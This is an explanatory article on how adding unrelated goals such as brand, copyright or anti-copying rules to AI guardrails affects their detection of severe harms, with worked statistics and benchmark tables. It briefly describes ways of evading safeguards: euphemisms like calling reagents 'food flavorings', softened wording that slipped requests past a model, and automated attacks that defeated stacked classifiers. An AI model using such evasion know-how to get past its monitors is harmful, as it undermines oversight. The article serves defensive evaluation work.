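# How adding unrelated goals to AI output filters and guardrails affects their core safety performance

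## What output filters do and how their safety is measured

An output filter, or guardrail, is a system separate from an AI model that checks the requests people send to the model, the answers it gives, or both. It can block an exchange, pass it to another model, or flag it for a person to review. Developers build guardrails mainly to catch severe harms, such as instructions for weapons or help with cyberattacks. Because every message already passes through the guardrail, it is also a convenient place to enforce other rules. A company might use it to keep a shopping assistant on topic, keep a rival's products out of its answers, or stop users from copying song lyrics or the model itself.

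The most direct way to test whether adding unrelated goals makes a safety filter worse at its original task is to measure how much dangerous content it catches before and after the change, at the same rate of false alarms. Nobody appears to have published that experiment on a deployed filter. The evidence comes from studies of related questions, and it is easy to misread without knowing how filters work and what their test results mean.

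### One request from start to finish

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a typical sequence for filters on Amazon's cloud service for running AI models. The guardrail first checks the user's request for everything the customer has configured it to detect: harmful content, banned topics, listed words and personal information. These checks run in parallel to save time. If any check blocks the request, the user gets a ready-made message and the service discards whatever the main model has generated. Otherwise, the guardrail also checks the model's answer, then releases it, replaces it with the ready-made message, or masks the personal details in it.

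Chat products complicate this because they show an answer while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at Anthropic that first scores the request alone, then scores the answer in small batches as it appears, each time together with the request. The request is included because attackers had got models to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", which looks harmless in the answer alone. The same team reduced compute with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

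According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, a classifier can decline a request before the model has written anything or partway through, and the programmer can have the system retry the request on a different Claude model. With this fallback, the user still gets an answer, usually from a less capable model. The filters also check files, web search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page about one of its strongest models, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

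### How developers build filters

The traditional way to build a guardrail, described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), starts with a policy, which is a set of written rules for what to flag. Staff collect thousands of examples, label each one safe or unsafe under the policy, and train a classifier on the labels. The classifier never sees the policy and has to infer the boundary from the examples. Adding a rule therefore requires new examples and another round of training, but the filter is fast and cheap to run. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent filter of this kind from the company Reflection. It processes an exchange once and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 14 fixed categories of harm.

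A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to act as a guardrail. Many guard models read the policy at the time of use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons in writing, and gives a verdict, so a customer can change the rules by editing the policy. This flexibility takes time and computing power, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. In areas such as biology and self-harm, the company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content, which a reasoning model then reviews.

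Probes cost even less to run. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes did about as well as prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, because they reused activations the main model had already computed. When a probe classified the clear cases and a language model classified the uncertain 8%, the error rate was lower than for either one alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

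### Detection, false alarms and rare harms

Most filters produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the filter flags an item. Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and detections, but detections fall more for some kinds of harmful content than for others. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports results for a request filter called Jev at different thresholds. Blunt harmful requests scored so high that nearly all of them stayed blocked across a wide range of thresholds, but more requests from a harder harmful set got through as the threshold rose.

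The detection rate, which papers usually call recall, is the share of harmful items that a filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. F1 combines precision and recall in one figure that is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, a filter with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 95 of the harmful exchanges and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore about 9%, and its F1 score is about 16%.

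The same filter, at the same threshold, would make 950 correct flags and one false one on a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items of similar difficulty. Its precision would be 99.9% and its F1 would be 97%. Unlike the detection rate and false positive rate, precision and F1 depend on how common harmful items are in the test set.

The figures in the example are realistic. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that a filter refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI likens detecting such rare messages to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate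 test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict a model's misbehaviour, tries to avoid it by reporting precision at a stated share of bad cases, 8%. The choice of share strongly affects precision. At 8%, the filter in the example would have a precision of nearly 99%.

### Which goals count as unrelated

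Core safety performance is how well a guardrail catches the severe harms it was built to catch, at a stated false positive rate. An unrelated objective is a goal added to the guardrail that does not concern those harms. Clear examples include finding posts about cheating on a gaming forum and fake reviews on a review site, both of which OpenAI suggests as uses for gpt-oss-safeguard. *Guardrails*, a catalogue from Mozilla.ai, lists a detector for off-topic requests alongside its detectors for unsafe content. A bank that forbids its assistant to discuss competitors is enforcing a brand rule, not a safety rule.

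Other cases are harder to place, partly because published lists of harms mix different kinds together. *DynaGuard* (2025) reproduces the category list for Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, which includes indiscriminate weapons and child exploitation alongside defamation, intellectual property and elections. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists violence and self-harm with copyright violation and "politically sensitive topics", which it defines as deliberate falsehoods about governments, history or public figures that could deceive the public. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes another guard model, goes much further and counts malicious caricature of political leaders as a risk. Readers will disagree about whether that category is a matter of public safety or censorship.

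Anti-copying rules are the most contested. Anthropic's refusal categories include cyberattacks and biological harm, but also requests that could help build competing AI models, which the company's commercial terms restrict, and requests that the model reproduce its internal reasoning. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that Anthropic would do better to drop the category for AI development entirely. A developer could reply that preventing copies is also a safety measure, because a copied model has the original's dangerous abilities without its filters. That argument has some force for copying but less for ordinary machine learning work, which Anthropic says can also trigger the filter. Whether or not the added goal counts as safety, researchers can test whether the filter catches fewer requests about bioweapons after the change.

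### Where a new goal enters

A new goal could enter a filter through its training data. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff narrowed the Fable 5 model's biology filter by rewriting its constitution (the written rules separating restricted content from allowed content), producing new training data from it and retraining the classifier. A new goal could be added the same way. It would bring its own examples, and the mix of examples matters. The Qwen Team found that doubling the ratio of safe to unsafe examples from 1:1 made its model more permissive, moving some borderline items from unsafe to safe.

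When a guard model takes its policy as part of its prompt, developers can add a new goal by adding text to the prompt, without retraining the model. The prompt in *DynaGuard* adds a fifteenth category, "Policy Violations", to Llama Guard's fourteen, with a slot where the user can paste any rule. The model then has to apply the old categories and the new rule in the same pass.

A company can also leave the first filter unchanged and run a second one beside it, as Amazon's parallel checks allow. The first filter still flags exactly what it flagged before, but the second adds its own false alarms to the total.

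That total matters because filters share limits even when they share no code. Users will tolerate only so many wrongly blocked requests. Computing power is also limited. OpenAI says safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total compute in some launches, and AWS charges customers for each type of policy they switch on. False positives also use up the time of the people who review flagged conversations, as Ovalle and colleagues point out. A company that adds a goal while keeping any of these limits fixed has to cut back somewhere, and one way is to raise the threshold on the original filter.

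### Why the false positive rate must stay fixed

A drop in a guardrail's detection rate doesn't show whether its classifier got worse or its threshold was raised. Suppose a company adds a copyright rule to its guardrail and then finds that it catches 90% of weapons requests, down from 95%. The retrained classifier may have become worse at telling weapons requests from chemistry homework, or it may be as good as before and someone raised the threshold to reduce complaints. If only the threshold changed, lowering it would restore the lost detections with a known increase in false alarms. If the classifier got worse, lowering the threshold would restore them only by flagging more harmless requests than before the rule was added.

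*Safety-Flag* (2026) ran several guard models on the same items. ShieldGemma raised false alarms on 3.8% of harmless items and missed 50.2% of harmful ones, while WildGuard raised false alarms on 13.1% and missed 10.9%. It is unclear from these four rates whether WildGuard is the better detector or only flags more readily, a common problem in published comparisons.

To compare filters fairly, researchers usually set each filter's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of harmless items, then compare how well they detect harmful ones. Ovalle and colleagues compared filters with and without this adjustment on the same 3,195 requests, and the rankings differed.

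| Filter | F1 at default setting | Harmless requests flagged at default | Harmful requests caught at a 5% limit | Harmful requests caught at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 11.6% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 8.6% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 76.5% | 4.8% | 66.1% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 78.4% | 29.3% | 43.2% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 64.0% | 5.9% | 47.1% | 61.9% |

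Iris Content Guard and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash have nearly the same F1 score. But when each may flag at most 5% of harmless requests, Iris catches 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek catches 46.6%. The gap arises because a model that reasons its way to a written verdict tends to produce scores close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold slightly removes many correct flags along with the false ones. Reflection built both Iris and the test, so the ranking may favor Iris, but DeepSeek's own drop from 87.3% under a looser limit to 46.6% does not depend on the ranking.

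The Qwen3Guard rows show this more clearly because both describe the same model. Strict mode counts the model's middle label, "controversial", as unsafe, while loose mode counts it as safe. Strict mode has a much higher F1, but it catches slightly less unsafe content than loose mode when their false positive rates are equal.

Even a 5% limit on false flags is loose by the standards of deployed filters. It would allow about 50,000 false flags in the million exchanges above, although test sets often use deliberately tricky harmless items, which any filter wrongly flags more often than ordinary traffic. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested four older guard models at a 1% limit, and they caught between 22.7% and 43.5% of harmful prompts about finance, medicine and law.

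Measured performance also depends on the unit of counting. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with a text-reading language model, each set to flag at most 5% of harmless records of AI agents at work. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the language model caught 72.7%. The comparison is fair because both had the same limit, but the results can't be compared with the figures in the table because the paper counts false alarms by whole record and detections by passage.

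Adding an unrelated goal to a filter also makes its safety harder to measure, because it changes what counts as a false alarm. If a model recites song lyrics, flagging the exchange is an error under a weapons policy but correct once the company adds a copyright rule. A before-and-after test therefore has to keep the original labels for severe harms and the same pool of harmless items, and record which rule triggered each flag. Otherwise, the overall detection rate could rise because the filter now catches lyrics, even if it misses more weapons requests.

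## How false alarms add up when filters share one budget

Adding a second filter can weaken a company's original safety filter, even if the company doesn't retrain it. To keep the total number of wrongly blocked requests the same, the company has to raise the threshold on at least one of the two filters. If it raises the original filter's threshold, that filter will detect less harmful content. The loss can be large or very small, depending mostly on how well the filter separates harmful from harmless content.

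### The combined false positive rate

Products that run several filters usually block a message if any one of them flags it. Check Point's *Policies*, a guide to the security company's guardrail service, describes this rule: a single detection by any active guardrail marks the whole request as flagged. A harmless message therefore gets through only if every filter passes it. Suppose filter number i wrongly flags a share fᵢ of harmless messages, and the filters make their mistakes independently. The chance of passing all n filters is then the product of the chances of passing each one, and the combined false positive rate F is the remainder:

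F = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

If ten filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless messages, a harmless message passes all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, so together the filters block about 9.6%. In a million harmless messages, that is about 96,000 wrongly blocked, compared with 10,000 for one filter.

Many filters have a false-alarm rate above 1% on ordinary traffic. *PGuard* (2026) reports that its family of guard models blocked between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless text queries on average. Ten independent filters that each block 4% of harmless messages would together block about a third of them.

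Filters rarely make mistakes independently, because some harmless messages trigger several of them. A nurse's question about lethal doses might trigger both a self-harm filter and a drugs filter, but only one answer is blocked. The combined false alarm rate can't be lower than the highest single rate or higher than the sum of all the rates. For ten filters at 1%, it lies between 1% and 10%, so the 9.6% expected if errors were independent is close to the worst case. Filters with unrelated goals are probably near the top of that range, since few harmless messages resemble both song lyrics and instructions for making nerve gas.

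Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how much false refusals overlapped across seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones, and counted a false refusal whenever a prompt got no answer, whether a safeguard blocked it or Vicuna declined. Each safeguard on its own had a false refusal rate between 8% and 39%. If their mistakes had been independent, at least one safeguard would have refused 81% of the prompts, but the actual figure was 60%. Part of this overlap comes from Vicuna, which refuses 8% of the prompts with no safeguard.

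When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven safeguards together, however, the system refused 83% of the prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards do more than pass or block messages. One adds instructions that make the model more likely to refuse, and the other has the model answer several scrambled copies of the request and takes a majority vote. Combining these two produced refusals that neither caused separately. The formula assumes that adding a filter doesn't change what the others receive, so a company that combines safeguards like these can't calculate the total from separate tests.

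Rules for AI agents can also block more actions as they accumulate. In *MetaAct*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built software that turns an agent's past failures into fixed rules, each of which blocks certain actions in a simulated environment such as a text-based science lab. The rules for a single task blocked 34.65% of actions. When the team merged rules from different tasks, up to about 33 at a time, the share rose to 44.61% for large sets of compatible rules and to 51.20% for rules with overlapping scopes. The overlapping rules blocked over half of the actions in more than a third of episodes.

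These figures count all blocked actions, including many that deserved blocking, so the increase is not only in false alarms. Every rule had passed a check against logs of earlier runs before the team merged it with others, yet the merged sets restricted the agent much more than the rules for a single task did.

### What a fixed budget costs in detection

A company that can't accept a 9.6% false alarm rate might require all ten filters together to block no more harmless traffic than the original filter did, which was 1%. If each filter has the same false alarm rate f, then (1 − f)¹⁰ must equal 0.99, so f is about 0.1%.

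Statisticians call this the Šidák correction. Leong (2026) describes it for running several statistical alarms side by side in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, and it holds when the alarms are independent. For alarms that may depend on each other in any way, Leong points to the Bonferroni correction, which divides the total by the number of alarms. Here both corrections give about 0.1%.

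How much detection the original filter loses depends on its scores. Suppose the scores of harmless messages follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the scores of harmful messages follow a curve of the same width with a higher mean, d. The number d measures how well the filter separates the two groups. If the threshold is t, then

detection rate = Φ(d − t)

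where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Take a filter whose means are 3 standard deviations apart:

1. To flag 1% of harmless messages, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean. The harmful mean is 0.67 above the threshold, and Φ(0.67) is about 75%. The filter catches three quarters of harmful messages.
2. To flag only 0.1% of harmless messages, the threshold must rise to 3.09. The harmful mean is now 0.09 below the threshold, and Φ(−0.09) is about 46%. The same filter catches less than half.

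With means 5 standard deviations apart, the same steps give Φ(2.67), or 99.6%, and Φ(1.91), or 97%.

| Distance between the means | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 0.1% | Missed per 1,000 harmful messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 37% | 14% | 628 and 862 |
| 3 | 75% | 46% | 250 and 535 |
| 4 | 95% | 82% | 47 and 181 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 97% | 4 and 28 |

The nine added filters lower a mediocre safety filter's detection rate by 29 percentage points and an excellent one's by less than three. But the excellent filter's misses increase sevenfold (last column). The number of misses may matter more than the small drop in the detection rate for harms where a single success can be disastrous and an attacker can keep trying.

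Deployed filters can have tighter budgets. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic set theirs to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. If ten goals split that total equally, each would get 0.01%. Detection would fall from 46% to 24% for the filter with a separation of 3, and from 97% to 90% for the one with a separation of 5.

All of this assumes the company holds total false alarms fixed. If it accepts more false alarms instead, the original filter catches as much as before.

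### How well current filters separate harm

A detection rate and its false positive rate give a rough estimate of d. Ovalle and colleagues report that Iris caught 93.2% of harmful answers when it could flag at most 5% of harmless ones. If the scores followed bell curves, the means would be about 3.1 standard deviations apart. The next best model, Shieldstral, caught 65.7%, which corresponds to a distance of about 2. On that test, a tighter false positive budget would therefore substantially lower even the best filter's detection rate.

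The separation also depends on the kind of harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 on two kinds of violation. It caught 85% of a curated set while wrongly blocking 9% of harmless items, a separation of about 2.4. It caught only 54% of prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads, while wrongly blocking 10% of harmless items, a separation of about 1.4. One filter can therefore lose much more detection on some harms than on others when its budget shrinks.

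Broad comparisons of guard models don't give enough information to predict these losses. For *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026), Artificial Analysis ran each model on 7,232 prompts from three public test sets. It partnered with NVIDIA, which produces several of the models tested, but says it did the analysis independently. The comparison reports recall and specificity, which is the share of safe prompts a model lets through (one minus the false positive rate). But Artificial Analysis reduced each model's output to a single safe-or-unsafe label, so the results describe one operating point per model and can't show how much detection would remain under a stricter limit on false positives.

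Artificial Analysis finds that some models catch more unsafe content but also block more safe content, and it recommends choosing between them by product. A child safety tool should be strict, even if it raises more false alarms, whereas a consumer chatbot should let safe content through. A company that uses one filter for both dangerous content and brand rules needs strict filtering for one purpose and permissive filtering for the other.

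Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, argue that any reduction in missed harm must make a guardrail system less useful or less convenient. They tested guardrails one at a time, and they work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products they compared. Microsoft's Azure filter had a perfect F1 score on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but only 0.010 on one collection of attacks. Enkrypt's own filter scored above 0.9 on both. If these results are right, the products differ in how well they distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, as well as in how strict they are, so a company can sometimes escape the trade-off by buying or training a better classifier.

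*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on tighter thresholds. Karne set the thresholds of seven monitors on 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, then tested the monitors on 344 harmful requests that Google's Gemma 4 model refused when they were blunt but answered when the wording was softer. The table below shows the share of these requests that each monitor caught. The last column shows the bell-curve model's prediction at 0.1%, given the result at 1%.

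| Monitor | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 0.1% | Bell-curve prediction at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 53% | 6% | 24% |
| WildGuard | 49% | 13% | 21% |
| Qwen3Guard | 29% | 0% | 9% |
| Attention probe | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Latent Guard | 24% | 7% | 7% |
| Linear probe | 22% | 2% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7% | 2% | 1% |

Five of the seven lost more detection than the model predicts, probably because a few harmless prompts get very high scores and the threshold has to rise a long way to exclude them. The result for gpt-oss-safeguard is especially uncertain because its scores are so close together near the maximum that numerical noise determines some verdicts.

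These requests were difficult, selected because soft wording had got them past Gemma. Karne also tested blunt versions of a larger set of 647, and WildGuard and Qwen3Guard each caught 99% of them at the 1% limit. That implies a separation of about 4.7 standard deviations, where the bell-curve model predicts only a modest loss. A company that tests a tighter threshold only on blunt requests could therefore conclude that the added goals barely reduce detection.

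### Giving the severe harms a larger share

A company can give the core filter most of the false alarm allowance and split the rest among the other nine filters, instead of dividing it equally. The next table shows the effect if each of the ten filters separates the content it is meant to catch from other content by 3 standard deviations, and the total false alarm rate stays at 1%.

| Core filter's allowance | Core detection | Allowance for each other filter | Detection by each other filter |
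|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 74% | 0.011% | 25% |
| 0.5% | 66% | 0.056% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 46% | 0.1% | 46% |

With a false-alarm allowance of 0.9%, the core filter performs only about one percentage point worse than it does with the whole budget. The first cuts to the allowance have little effect because they barely move the threshold. Later cuts have a larger effect, and going from 0.2% to 0.1% lowers performance by about eight points.

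Under this arrangement, each of the other filters catches a quarter of its targets instead of nearly half. The company may accept that for a rule about staying on topic, because a missed violation does little damage, but it may be less willing to do so for a rule with legal consequences, such as one against reproducing copyrighted text.

The software also has to allow such a division. Check Point describes a four-level sensitivity setting that customers choose for a whole policy. According to that description, a customer who relaxes the setting because the detector for suspicious links raises too many false alarms would also relax the detector for attacks on the model. Separate thresholds for each goal would avoid this problem. The company's default policy runs all its own guardrails at the strictest level, and the guide warns customers to configure their policies to avoid a high false positive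 rate.

Even a careful division of the budget holds only for the traffic on which the company measured it. When Karne applied the thresholds from WildChat to another set of chatbot logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless prompts instead of 1%. Tightening the thresholds to meet the 1% limit on the new logs raised WildGuard's misses from 177 to 258 of the 344 requests. A change in who uses a product can therefore reduce detection as much as adding a goal does.

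### When an extra filter makes up for the loss

An extra filter can also catch harmful content that the core filter missed. For example, a filter for suspicious links might happen to stop a request for nerve gas.

In the ten-filter example, with equal shares and a separation of 3, the core filter's detection falls from 75% to 46%. To restore the system's detection to 75%, each of the nine added filters would need to catch about 8% of the dangerous requests, independently of the core filter and of each other. A filter with no connection to weapons would flag weapons requests about as often as harmless messages, or 0.1% of the time, and nine such filters would raise the total only to about 47%. But nine filters that each had a weak ability to recognise danger could be enough, since catching 8% at that threshold takes a separation of only about 1.7.

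Added filters help most when they work differently from the original. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested combinations of filters on 560 agent actions that a safety system should block, such as deleting a database. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of the actions, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed only 1.3%, close to the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. Two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their mistakes were independent.

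A filter's own accuracy was a poor predictor of how much it added to a stack of filters. When Yang added a pack of cloud-service rules to the rule layer, the layer missed 20% fewer harmful actions, but the pack caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed. The rule layer missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a set it had not been designed for.

A second filter can be especially useful against attacks aimed at the first. Leong used automated attacks to produce 49 harmful inputs that a safety classifier scored as safe. Llama Guard, which the attacks had not targeted, flagged 37 of them, and another classifier flagged 46. The second filter helped less when the attack took both classifiers into account. In one such test, an attack with full access to two closely related models got 11 of 20 prompts past both.

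Yang and Leong show that additional filters can catch more harm, but neither shows that a stack beats a single filter with the same number of false alarms. Karne made that comparison for all 21 pairs of the seven monitors. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the 344 difficult requests at a 1% false positive rate. Adding WildGuard, also set to 1%, reduced the misses to 108. But the pair wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed only 116 when Karne allowed it the same 1.8%. Most of the second monitor's apparent benefit therefore came from allowing more false alarms.

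When Karne held each pair to a total false alarm rate of 1%, no pair beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone. The gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard pair missed 163 requests, and all seven monitors together missed 184. Averaging that pair's scores, instead of blocking when either monitor flags, reduced its misses to 133, but it was the only pair that beat the best single monitor this way.

All of Karne's monitors look for harmful requests, so even this test doesn't include an unrelated goal. The closest approximation is pairing a monitor with one that recognises few of these requests. On its own, Llama Guard 3 caught only 7% of them, and sharing the 1% false-alarm budget with it raised gpt-oss-safeguard's misses from 153 to 216. A filter for brand rules or song lyrics would probably catch even fewer of the requests while also using part of the false-alarm budget.

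## Training one classifier on many categories

Retraining a safety filter to enforce an extra rule can change its scores for dangerous requests, even if the threshold stays the same. The filter may get better at its original task, or it may get worse, which is called negative transfer. In most of the experiments below, extra categories helped more often than they hurt, but few of those categories were as unrelated to safety as a brand rule.

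### How tasks share one network

A neural network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a formula called the loss measures the network's errors on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the loss fastest, so each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

In multi-task training, several tasks share most or all of the weights, and training minimises a weighted sum of their losses. For two tasks:

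L(θ) = m₁L₁(θ) + m₂L₂(θ)

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, L₁ and L₂ are the losses on the two tasks, and the multipliers m₁ and m₂ set how much each task counts. Developers often set the multipliers without meaning to. If they pool the examples for both tasks and count every example equally, each task's multiplier is its share of the examples.

A small training step of size η changes the loss on the first task by about

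ΔL₁ ≈ −η(m₁|g₁|² + m₂ g₁·g₂)

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two losses. The dot product g₁·g₂ is positive if the gradients point in broadly similar directions, and then training on the second task also improves the first. If it is negative, the second task slows progress on the first, and with a large enough multiplier it makes the first task worse.

Suppose a chemistry tutoring company has a filter with one score and two weights. The first weight sets how much chemical vocabulary raises the score, and the second sets how much a request for step-by-step instructions raises it. The filter flags weapons requests, and the company now wants it to flag off-topic requests too. At some point in training, the best step for the weapons examples is to raise the first weight by 3 and the second by 1. The best step for the off-topic examples is to lower the first weight by 2, because chemical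 vocabulary is a sign that a request is on topic, and to raise the second by 2. The dot product of the two steps is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 2 = −4.

1. With the weapons examples alone, progress on the weapons task is 3² + 1² = 10.
2. If both tasks count equally, the first weight rises by 1 and the second by 3. Progress on weapons is 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6, so the filter still improves, but more slowly.
3. If the off-topic task counts three times as much, the first weight falls by 3 and the second rises by 7. Progress on weapons is 3 × (−3) + 1 × 7 = −2, so the filter gets worse at catching weapons requests.

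Slower progress may not matter, because the company can train for longer. The end point matters more. Training settles where m₁g₁ + m₂g₂ = 0. If both gradients are zero, neither task is limiting the other, at least for small changes in the weights. Otherwise, they point in exactly opposite directions, and any small change that helps one task hurts the other. A network with more weights is more likely to avoid this conflict. In the example, the company could also give the filter a separate score for each rule, so that chemical vocabulary could raise one score and lower the other.

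Training a filter on one task improves its performance on another when both depend on the same skills. For example, a filter that learns to recognize fraud requests disguised as role-play can use that skill to recognize weapons requests disguised the same way. Varied examples also make it harder for the filter to rely on superficial cues such as single words.

### Evidence that extra categories help

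*Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues at DynamoAI, 2025) compared classifiers trained on one policy each with a single classifier trained on many. The main versions of both started from the same 1.1-gigabyte language model. Each single-policy classifier trained on at most 5,000 examples. The multi-policy classifier trained first on a million synthetic examples covering 251,000 policies, then on fewer than 1,000 further examples. Each synthetic example came with a description of the relevant policy.

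On seven public tests of toxicity, content safety and prompt injection, the multi-policy classifier had an average F1 of 90.5%, compared with 82.0% for the single-policy ones. It did better on six and slightly worse on BeaverTails, a content safety test (76.2% against 77.8%). The team also tested four policies of its own, including two business rules that forbid financial and tax advice.

| Policy | Single-policy classifier, F1 | Multi-policy classifier, F1 | Merged classifier, F1 |
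|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe discussions | 87.7% | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| Financial advice | 86.2% | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| Tax advice | 82.5% | 85.0% | 86.1% |
| Prompt injection | 88.3% | 87.3% | 88.6% |

These results are encouraging for a company that wants one filter to cover both safety and business rules. But the multi-policy classifier had a million extra training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from sharing weights across policies.

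The last column shows the result of model merging, which combines the weights of classifiers after training. One of the methods the team used, TIES, keeps only the largest changes that training made to each classifier's weights. It then decides by vote whether each weight should go up or down, and averages only the changes in that direction. This keeps opposite changes to the same weight from canceling out, a problem much like gradient conflict. The team tried up to 50 mixtures of the best classifiers and kept the one with the highest F1 on a separate set of examples. Merging raised the prompt injection score to just above that of the single-policy classifier. However, the team ran this search separately for each policy, so the merged scores don't come from one filter that handles all four.

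O'Neill and colleagues also found that the multi-policy classifier did better on average when they adapted it to a policy by retraining only its final layer rather than the whole network. A company could add a rule the same way, by training a new final layer for it and leaving everything else unchanged. The scores for the original harms would not change, but the new rule would add its own false alarms.

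An older experiment is easier to interpret because all its models learned from the same data. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced a guard model that detects harmful requests, harmful answers, and refusals by the main model, and compared it with three models that each learned one of these tasks. The combined model scored higher on seven of nine measures. Its largest gain was on public tests of harmful answers, where F1 rose from 76.4% to 82.4%. The two losses were at most half a percentage point, one of them on harmful requests (from 89.2% to 88.9%). Detecting refusals differs from detecting harm, but the two tasks are closely connected because an answer that refuses a dangerous request is rarely harmful.

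Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues at NVIDIA tested whether naming more categories helps in *Aegis2.0* (2025). Their dataset contains 34,248 requests and exchanges sorted into 12 core categories of harm and nine narrower ones, such as malware, fraud and copyright. They trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the same examples, with the same safe and unsafe labels. For one version, the prompt listed only the core categories and the training labels grouped the rest as "other". The other version used the full list.

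The full list raised average F1 on four outside tests from 78.7% to 80.3%, and the team concluded that a more detailed list helps a model tell safe from unsafe content. But the result depends on the rest of the training data. When the team added 5,200 examples of models refusing harmful requests, the short list did slightly better, at 81.3% against 80.8%. Even without those examples, the full list lowered F1 on OpenAI's moderation test from 78.9% to 75.9%.

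Adding policies to a filter's training data may also improve its performance mainly on those policies. *UniGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model unrelated to DynamoAI's, reports that adding policy data from one benchmark's training set raised the score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3. Scores on two other benchmarks rose only slightly.

### Newer versions that lose ground on older risks

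The best-known evidence that wider coverage can weaken a filter comes from comparing successive versions of commercial and open guard models. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models on its benchmark, also called GuardSet-X, which has more than 100,000 examples based on over 150 real policies in eight areas, including social media, finance, law and cybersecurity. Each harmful example has a generated harmless counterpart on the same subject, so a filter can't do well by reacting to the subject alone.

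Kang and colleagues compared four versions of Meta's Llama Guard on risks drawn from the rules of Instagram, which Meta also owns. Average F1 across 23 risk categories rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth. The largest gain was in misinformation, from 0.045 to 0.692, and cybersecurity rose from 0.472 to 0.797. But F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth. The researchers warn that models may get worse at detecting common harms as developers add emerging ones.

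Results from the other areas complicate the claim that coverage grows with each version. The table shows F1 for five parts of the benchmark.

| Area | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media messaging | 33.1% | 49.7% | 61.2% | 62.1% |
| Finance | 23.7% | 64.6% | 49.6% | 58.5% |
| European privacy law | 16.1% | 64.4% | 32.7% | 6.0% |
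| Code generation | 28.3% | 51.0% | 13.8% | 39.0% |
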